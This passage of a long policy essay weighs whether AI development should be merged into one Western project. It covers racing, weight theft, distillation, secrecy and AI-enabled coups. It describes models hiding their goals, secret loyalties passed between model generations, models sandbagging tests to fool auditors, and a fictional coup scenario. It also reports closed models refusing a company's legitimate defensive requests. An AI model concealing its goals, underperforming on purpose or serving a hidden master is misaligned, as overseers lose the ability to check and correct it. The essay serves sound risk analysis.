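John Wentworth, an AI researcher, thought the analysis had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would greatly slow progress. His example was nuclear fusion. He argued that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for ever larger machines, and research on the alternatives largely stopped. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics, so centralisation may have been a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. The example doesn't settle much, because nobody knows whether the neglected designs would have worked.

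Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on a copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* on another forum, gave a more general reason to expect delay. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and how to find errors in a training run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a single project depends on whatever management it happens to have. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than speed it up, but said a large enough gain in computing power could change her mind.

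People who fear an uncontrolled superintelligence may welcome the delay, because it gives researchers more time to learn how to align one. Davidson accepted that this was reasonable, but he did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything alike, because it would also make the project worse at safety work. Delay also uses up the lead over China that was supposed to give the project time to be careful, so it helps most if China is far behind or slows down too.

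### More projects, more chances of failure

The LessWrong critic's main argument holds even if nobody cuts corners. The critic compares building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, where more projects mean more draws. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, five projects would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. The critic thinks one would be enough to destroy humanity, and that an aligned AI built three months earlier would not help much, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it.

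Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. Davidson argued that even one responsible company could change the outcome for everyone. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce experimental evidence that ordinary training creates systems that seek power, which would push every other developer to take more care. He would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The critic answered that sharing a solution would mean giving competitors valuable secrets, which companies had shown little willingness to do.

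Davidson conceded that his argument is strongest for AI at or near its present level. He said the balance could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. He and his critic therefore disagree less about superintelligence than they first appear to.

The 23 per cent figure, however, assumes that the draws are independent. If all the companies use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined risk will be closer to that of a single project. A single project would also draw more than once, because it would build one model after another. Merging therefore lowers the risk only if the new project trains fewer dangerous models in total or inspects each one more carefully.

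### Theft

A developer's most valuable secret is its model's parameters, or weights. According to Forethought's analysis, one project might guard them better than several would, because it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money, and the government's best protection.

A single project would also be a larger target. Thieves might try harder and start earlier, leaving less time to build defences. Some weaknesses also grow with the size of the organisation, since every employee and building is a possible way in. In Hadshar's example, a government replaces three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 to beat China. The project would have one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people who might leak or spy.

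The LessWrong critic used invented numbers to illustrate the opposite case. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project, dividing its effort among three might reduce its chance against each to 33 per cent. But it needs to succeed only once, and its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of theft from each fell to about 21 per cent. This calculation again assumes that the attempts are independent, and also that the three models are equally valuable. One of the authors replied that security only has to be good enough, and expected the American government to be able to protect two to five projects to the second-highest level of a common five-level security scale, and perhaps to the highest.

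Another commenter challenged the claim that a single project would attract more theft, arguing that a model with a given level of capability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. The commenter added that a single project might reach that level sooner but would guard the model better. The authors replied that China would see a merger as a sign that America considered AGI the one thing that mattered and meant to dominate, so China would try harder to steal the same model. They changed "incentive" to "motivation" in their text as a result. They also suspect that centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest reasons to keep trying.

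Guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the leader's outputs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports a warning from three American agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI. They said six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, routing them through intermediaries and large pools of paid accounts. The agencies also said that by mid-2026 one of the six, Z.AI, had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way to develop its own models' reasoning.

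A single project could block distillation by selling no access to its best models. But Hadshar and Davidson hope to limit the project's power partly by having it sell access widely. They suggest a project that does only pre-training and safety testing and shares models slightly behind its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would prevent a domestic race to train larger models while keeping the market competitive. Foreign developers could still copy the many models on sale, but the project would already have better ones.

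### Too few people checking

Secrecy helps protect against theft, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it would make the AI itself more dangerous. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicts that any project that reaches AGI will try to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak information.

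Kokotajlo recalls that Manhattan Project physicists worried the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then did the calculations and concluded it would not. He expects an AGI project to face arguments with similar stakes but to settle them with fewer calculations and more guesswork, because no theory predicts what goals a trained system will have. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned but that the people in charge believe is aligned.

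He once thought openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he had concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He still wants to keep the weights away from terrorists, but he proposes that developers publish what their best internal systems can do, explain why they think those systems are safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test them under close monitoring. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults.

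The objection applies to any secret project, and separate companies can be secretive too. A merger would make the problem worse in one respect, because it would remove rivals who have both the expertise to find faults and a reason to expose them. But it would also make openness less risky. Kokotajlo's argument that spies will learn everything anyway is more convincing for a foreign state than for an American competitor, so a separate company that publishes might help its domestic rivals catch up. A merged project would have no domestic rivals, so its managers could let in far more outsiders, though each additional researcher would still make distillation harder to detect.

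### The verdict on merging

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising AI development in a single project is probably net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup more likely, although they stress that this is very unclear. They expect the gains from less racing and better security to be too small to outweigh this risk. They say they could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, if only a single project could be secure enough, or if China lacks the computing power to speed up. They could also be wrong if there are reliable ways to limit a single project's power, though they had not seen any. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

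Their verdict also reflects their view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. A higher risk would make it more important to reduce racing and the number of chances for a catastrophe, but it wouldn't automatically favour a merger, which could worsen racing with China. One commenter thought that if AI is likely to take over, or if the step from human-level to superhuman AI is small, the number of projects hardly matters, only the quality of the first to finish.

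In the later exchange with his critic on LessWrong, Davidson said that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were better than six. In the race model with no knowledge of capabilities, µ = 1 and full enmity, going from six teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 83 to 50 per cent. A second project keeps the first from being the only holder, but it also creates a race between them.

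## Could a single holder seize power?

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because they think it would make a coup more likely. They worry about an AI that does obey its holder. They argue that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work.

### The people who could refuse

Dean Ball set out the political theory behind the first premise in a 2026 essay that launched the blog of his Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. (He writes that the views are his own.) He argues that power has always rested on labour. A state needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out its decisions, and taxpayers whose work pays for both. David Hume concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres earned the state's revenue, a ruler would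 have little reason to bargain with the population.

Ball takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power would be enough to prevent tyranny. Ball thinks people could keep voting and still lose their influence. He also fears a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions, so he doesn't conclude that power should be spread as widely as possible. Like Madison, he wants a balance in which ambitious people and institutions restrain one another and no small group can dominate the rest.

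Such a balance would not by itself restore what Ball says people may lose. Madison's rival institutions all needed voters, soldiers or taxpayers, so each had a reason to seek popular support. Two institutions that ran on AI could restrain each other without needing anybody else. Ball also wants individuals to keep broad access to AI and control over how they use it, which partly answers this objection.

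The first premise is sound, but the need for cooperation has often been a weak protection. Many dictators have secured cooperation for decades through pay and fear, since it is dangerous to refuse alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An army of machines could lack both the loyalty and the expectation.

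People could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI becomes more competitive than people, decision-makers who keep people involved lose out to those who don't. Companies that replace their workers can then use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In an interview with Hadshar, 80,000 Hours presented a version in which elections continue and voters grow richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. A safeguard that detects plots would not prevent this, because there might be no plot.

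### Whether AI could replace them

The second premise requires AI far more capable than that of 2026. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. They calculate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them.

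The calculation shows how many workers a project could afford if the technology existed, but not when AI will be able to do the work. Officials and researchers would probably be easier to replace than soldiers, for the same reasons that armies are generally slow to adopt new technology.

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter might need to automate only part of the army. This is less certain than the history suggests, because troops who would stand aside for fellow soldiers might fight robots that obeyed one person.

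### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys the robots, because a threat of war may leave too little time to resolve the question.

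It is also hard to specify what the robots should do. A leader has real legal authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the government may disagree about what the law permits. Current military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for obeying the law. To prevent coups, designers would have to build machines that sometimes refuse orders that a commander insists are legal. Many people would hesitate to trust a machine with that judgement, and it could also refuse orders it should obey.

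A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the army or the government while pursuing the aims of somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered the deception in such models basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect this to change once AI does most AI research, because an executive could then order the work without involving another human. The first compromised generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, years before the armed forces used any of them.

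They don't assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one, since detection methods will improve too. They worry more that auditors will have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

The last mechanism, exclusive access to the best AI, could work even if the armed forces had not adopted AI. A small group might use its systems to design and build weapons without engineers who could alert the authorities. It might also use them to plan a conventional takeover, write better propaganda for it, and search the constitution thoroughly for gaps. If the state did have autonomous weapons, the group could try to hack them.

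Access could narrow if rising costs or a government merger reduced the number of leading projects, or if automation reduced the number of people inside each project who need to use its best models. Executives might also demand versions without safeguards for themselves, arguing that the safeguards made them less productive. Some narrowing has already happened for good reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models' most dangerous cyber capabilities to selected users, which keeps them away from criminals but also leaves most people without them.

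These mechanisms can reinforce one another. An openly loyal workforce could insert secret loyalties, and a secretly loyal model could give its master exclusive access by deliberately performing badly for everyone else.

### Project Prometheus

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine the three mechanisms in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the United States government merges advanced AI development into Project Prometheus and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. As superintelligence approaches, he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

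Reeves gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next. Security tests find nothing, because no outside organisation has AI nearly as capable as the project's. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks built with these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and military leaders cannot override the machines.

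The government is the official holder for most of this story, but Reeves takes over that role long before the coup. He acts partly because he distrusts the people above him and doesn't set out to rule, so screening candidates for ambition might not have kept him out.

The coup would fail if any of several things went differently. Congress could limit Reeves's authority, or his researchers could object before he replaces them all. The armed forces could buy from another supplier or automate too little for the robots to prevail. The secret loyalty also has to work on the day, and Reeves cannot openly rehearse. If these five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the scenario would happen about 3 per cent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the conditions are not independent and a plotter could also succeed by other routes. A project with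 no rival, for example, is more likely both to supply the whole army and to defeat its auditors.

### Estimates of the danger

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, Forethought newsletter, November 2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought superintelligence 70 per cent likely, and alignment 50 per cent likely if it arrived, would multiply 0.23 by 0.7 and 0.5 and get about 8 per cent. That figure excludes coups by people who wrongly believed their AI was aligned.

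Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government.

Torges lists the routes with their main obstacles and gives a probability for each. His figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose an inconsistency or a forgotten obstacle, but the result is still a judgement. He gives wide ranges and names the questions whose answers would most change his mind. His 23 per cent total is therefore best read as one informed person's opinion, and his reasons for ranking the routes are probably more useful.

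The estimate is a single total for the whole future, so it also doesn't show how much danger a merger would add. The two largest routes support different conclusions about a merger. Fear of a foreign autocracy might be a reason to want one strong Western project, but such a project would also bring the head of government and the leading developer together.

A much larger group of experts also ranks concentrated power among the worst dangers from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Power centralisation came fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the order among the four means little. When each expert chose three main concerns, 23.5 per cent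 included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These figures look close to Torges's but measure something different.

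| | Torges's estimate | The Delphi panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 23% | 18%, or 11% with precautions |
| Outcome | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits |
| Period | Superintelligence arrives this century | 2025 to 2030 |
| Must alignment succeed? | Yes | No such condition |
| Who judged | One author | Experts on this risk |

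The panel's definition includes growing inequality, and harm could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody seized power. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it offers little support for any particular probability of a coup.

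### Could safeguards bind a single project?

Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and making any such project as coup-proof as possible. One proposed safeguard is to audit models for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Merging projects into one makes this harder, because no rival would have AI good enough to help. The auditors might have to rely on the project's own systems, which could conceal the loyalties being investigated. Auditors could start early, while people can still check models without AI help, and then audit every generation, but missing one compromised generation could be enough to defeat the safeguard.

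A second safeguard is to divide authority. Governments could bar any one person from directing enough military AI for a coup, and armies could buy their systems from several suppliers. If a single project built the underlying model, different firms might still adapt it, but all the versions could share any secret loyalty it had. Congress and the courts could also have access to the best AI, so that the president's lawyers and strategists did not have an overwhelming advantage. Divided authority is a good defence against someone like Reeves acting alone, but it is weaker against collusion, and Torges's estimate includes groups of up to 24 people.

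Selling access widely would give outsiders AI almost as good as the project's, and the project would have a reason to keep its paying customers satisfied. But no responsible project would sell superhuman hacking or weapons design to everyone, and those are the capabilities most useful in a coup. Even a short delay before release could leave customers far behind once AI had sped up the project's research. Customers would also lose their leverage if the project could fund itself without them.

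The most direct safeguard is to train the AI to refuse to help with coups. Developers could write this rule into the document that describes how a model should behave, and have independent groups test whether the model follows it. In the Prometheus scenario, a refusal by either the adviser or the research systems would have blocked Reeves's plan. An AI that refused would restore one of the protections that society loses when machines replace people.

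Companies currently write these rules themselves, though, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In a February interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei suggested that "systems of representative government" might have input into it, but said he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. A holder who can write the rules can also change them, or train another model without them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no leader could remove government oversight alone, and that a safeguard is harder to abandon if it imposes little burden and has a persuasive justification. Some leaders might also consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, and good safeguards would remove that opportunity. They add that powerful people have reason to support these protections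 now, since they can't be sure they would be the ones to win.

These replies are most convincing early on, while the project still needs its staff. A director who cancelled the audits while he depended on hundreds of researchers would give them a reason to resign or warn the public. If AI had already replaced them, there might be nobody left to object. The safeguards would have to be working before the project could do without its staff, and the people enforcing them would need systems and money that the project could not withdraw. Government oversight raises the same worry if officials no longer share power, and it offers little protection if the head of government is the one seizing it.

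### Would a government stop a company in time?

Torges thinks a company acting alone is less dangerous because its government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, while the largest national economy accounts for up to a quarter. States also have armies, police and courts, and a company's data centres are on some state's territory.

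The government has to notice the danger before it can act. An executive with a secretly loyal model could hide its real abilities from inspectors by telling it to do badly in tests. If AI had replaced most of the staff, fewer people could report what was happening. If progress accelerated sharply, an inspection every few months might come too late. A government would have a better chance of noticing if it had its own experts inside the company and could track how the company used its computing power, since large amounts of computing are harder to hide than a model's abilities.

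Even a government that saw the danger might not act. *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that David Rothkopf, a former American official, doubts that public institutions can restrain companies whose leaders have so much political influence. His examples include permission for Elon Musk's SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit. The report notes that this decision doesn't prove Musk received improper favours, so it is weak evidence that regulators have failed. Still, Rothkopf identifies a gap in the reassuring argument, because a government's ability to stop a company matters only if its leaders want to use it.

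The company's own board might act sooner, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that corporate governance is neither designed nor tested for governing political power, and that a chief executive could outwit the directors or collude with them. Partly for this reason, it tentatively favours a first AGI project led by a government. Torges's figures don't contradict this, because he estimates how likely each route is, not how well each kind of holder would govern. But they do suggest that moving a project from a company to a government would remove the danger of a takeover by the company and increase the danger of one by the head of government. The state could try to stop a company acting alone, but a head of government who controls the project may already command the forces that would otherwise stop a takeover.

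## Would many holders keep one another in check?

If a single holder is dangerous because nobody could stop it, the obvious remedy is to have several. Much of the appeal of this arrangement is that it doesn't require the holders to be good people. Rivals with similar AI could deter one another, because each could retaliate if attacked. They could expose one another's plots, because a competitor's AI might find a secret loyalty that a weaker auditor would miss. They could also find and fix the weaknesses an attacker would use.

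@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives a small example of such defence. When Hugging Face came under attack, it turned to closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It defended itself instead with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If there had been only one provider, a refusal would have left Hugging Face without AI help. But the closed models were capable enough, and giving verified defenders fuller access to them might have worked just as well.

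### Rival firms, access for everyone and open weights

People who favour distributing control may want several rival developers, access for everyone to one company's system, or open weights. A good argument for one of these can be a poor argument for another.

Deterrence is mainly an argument for control by a few rival companies or states. Each would be large enough to retaliate and have much to lose, and an attack would be easier to trace with so few suspects. But deterrence would do little to protect everyone else if the rivals made a deal with one another. Dean Ball, who favours a balance of power, warns that decentralisation cannot solve every problem, since AI agents can also act in ways that nobody authorised.

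Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that everyone should have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, after which people would live "on a dole of its output". Progress, he says, has always come from individuals following their own aspirations. That may be a good reason to give people capable assistants, but it is a weak answer to the fear of a coup, because Meta could still withdraw the assistants.

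Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that the company might publish less. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of its later model, Muse Spark.

Open weights protect users from the developer, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but that also means nobody can take it back from criminals. According to @IT, Anthropic has consistently argued that open models lack safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Critics reply that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. This is a reasonable point about present models, but a superintelligence might be good at getting around those obstacles.

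### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks distributed power is stable only where defence is easy. He calls his philosophy d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect more than they destroy and that don't give more power to a central authority.

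He argues that each half of this fails without the other. If everyone has powerful technology and attack is easier than defence, there is a constant danger of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. If a central authority provides the defence, it may itself be a source of risk. He gives the example of Covid, writing that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

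Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus appearing in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing it, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it, and open instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected. Because most buildings already filter their air, this is enough to end the outbreak in two months. The defence would work no matter who made the virus, and no powerful authority would have to impose it.

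Buterin thinks the most compelling objection is that there may not be enough time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, few of these defences will be ready. Defence may also take longer to deploy than attack, since one laboratory can release a virus but millions of buildings need filters.

Buterin suggests two ways to buy time. One is legal liability for harm, which could fall on users, on the companies that build or offer AI, and even on the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, who would then have a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week, and the signatures would cover every chip or none. So even this decentralised plan gives a few organisations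 the power to stop all these chips in an emergency. He sees both measures as temporary because he expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

### The offence-defence balance

The case for distributing control depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, defence has the advantage. The balance differs between kinds of conflict, so AI might favour defenders in computer networks and attackers in biology.

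Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But easier conquest may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a strong advantage for defence is best for both, but a moderate advantage for offence is worse than a large one. In the moderate case, states have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and any wars are large. With a large offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less damaging. If the weapons are superintelligences, however, even a quick war might be a catastrophe.

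Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that a technology's balance between offense and defense can shift simply because both sides invest more. In one of their models, a computer system has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds and fixes D, with no connection between which flaws each side finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average it has A × (N − D)/N ways in.

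If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can use about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Greater effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion, where armies leave gaps along a border until they are large enough to fill it.

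AI that makes it easier to search for flaws would move both sides further along this curve. It might also lead them to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But the model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, programmers keep adding code, and many owners are slow to install fixes.

The pattern also has exceptions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target. About one missile gets through in an attack of 10, but about 100 get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the defence has grown as much as the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would start to interfere with one another. They leave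 attacks with pathogens to future work. That gap matters a lot here because a single release might be enough and the defender would have billions of people to protect.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, citing death rates in conflict that show no clear long-run trend. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, for example, but they have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because their owners fear retaliation.

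### If anyone could destroy a city

Fear of retaliation does not restrain everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "black ball" for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

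Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

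The more damage a technology can do, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilisation. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. But he thinks a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions from a single release would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

This argument is strongest against open weights. A company that offers a superintelligence to everyone can still train it to refuse to design a pathogen, but someone with a private copy can remove the refusal. Making the system obedient doesn't help, because it would then obey a user who wants to cause harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people and the way it would lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control.

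A few rival governments are much less likely to include anyone from the apocalyptic residual. The more relevant danger for them is what Bostrom calls "safe first strike". If nuclear submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed. Each side would then have had reason to fear the other, and that fear could have started a war neither wanted.

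Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once some technology makes it practical to prevent the damage, and Buterin hopes defensive inventions will do this. They disagree about what to do if such inventions come too late. Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance, but Buterin distrusts the authorities who would run them.

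### Many obedient superintelligences

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, thinks a world with many holders could end in disaster even if alignment succeeds. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge like power. He doubts the first holder would use its AI to stop everyone else from building one. If AI progressed fairly slowly, stopping them would take sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring. That effort could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the holder might not dare to try.

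AIs capable of improving themselves would then spread. Herd expects that sooner or later somebody would tell one to hide, build its own factories, make itself more intelligent and take over. It is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to prevent one, so he thinks that whoever attacked first and held nothing back would probably win. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with more and more players. Whatever the others do, each player does better by attacking, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The game is also played only once, so nobody can punish an attacker in a later round.

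One critic saw a contradiction, because if attacking first wins, the first holder could have stopped all the others, and if stopping them is too hard, attacking first doesn't win either. Herd answered that a successful attack could still be difficult and bloody, so a cautious holder might delay and let a worse holder attack first. This reply works only if some later holder is much more ruthless than the first and at least as able to win.

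Others doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology. They also pointed out that every holder would have superhuman advice, presumably including a warning if a fight was likely to end in disaster for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma may also be too bleak a comparison. A government that prefers a secure peace to victory gains nothing by attacking peaceful rivals. It would attack only out of fear, which inspections or guarantees might reduce.

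Herd thinks people could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely. He notes that the nuclear stand-off has had only nine participants so far. He hopes that the first people to discuss world politics with a superhuman AI will see the danger, agree to stop further development and share the benefits.

### Counting the holders

Suppose that each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that nobody can stop, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 0.5 per cent for five holders and 39 per cent for 500. The chance also grows with time, and five holders would reach the same 39 per cent over a century.

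These results depend on two assumptions, that the holders are independent and that there is no defence. The table shows how the yearly risk changes without these assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | 5 holders | 50 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, no defence | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| A shared defence stops 90% of attempts | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
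| Each other holder has a separate 1% chance of stopping an attempt | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| All holders fail together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A shared defence helps, but it would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts to make 500 holders as safe as five undefended ones. Mutual checking works better if every holder is also a separate guard. The risk then rises to about 3.6 per cent with 100 holders and falls as more are added, because an attacker with 499 watchful rivals will almost always meet one who can stop it. This is the most favourable result for wide distribution, but it depends on the rivals noticing different things. If they all ran the same defensive software, they would miss the same attacks, and hundreds of guards would give little more protection than one. They might give no protection against a pathogen that spread before anybody noticed it.

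It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If all the holders failed together, extra holders would add no risk, but no unaffected rival would be left to help. One holder's preparations could also frighten the others, and the 0.1 per cent figure might then rise for all of them in the same year.

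Some holders would also be more likely than others to cause a catastrophe. Five governments with vetted staff would pose less risk per holder than 500 assorted buyers. If open weights eventually put a superintelligence on 100 million laptops, and each owner had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, there would be about 100 attempts a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1 per cent, a defence would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of them.

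### How fast capability spreads

Perhaps no one will get to choose how many holders there are. Each developer decides only whether to release its own weights, and if one does, everyone else gets a model of that quality.

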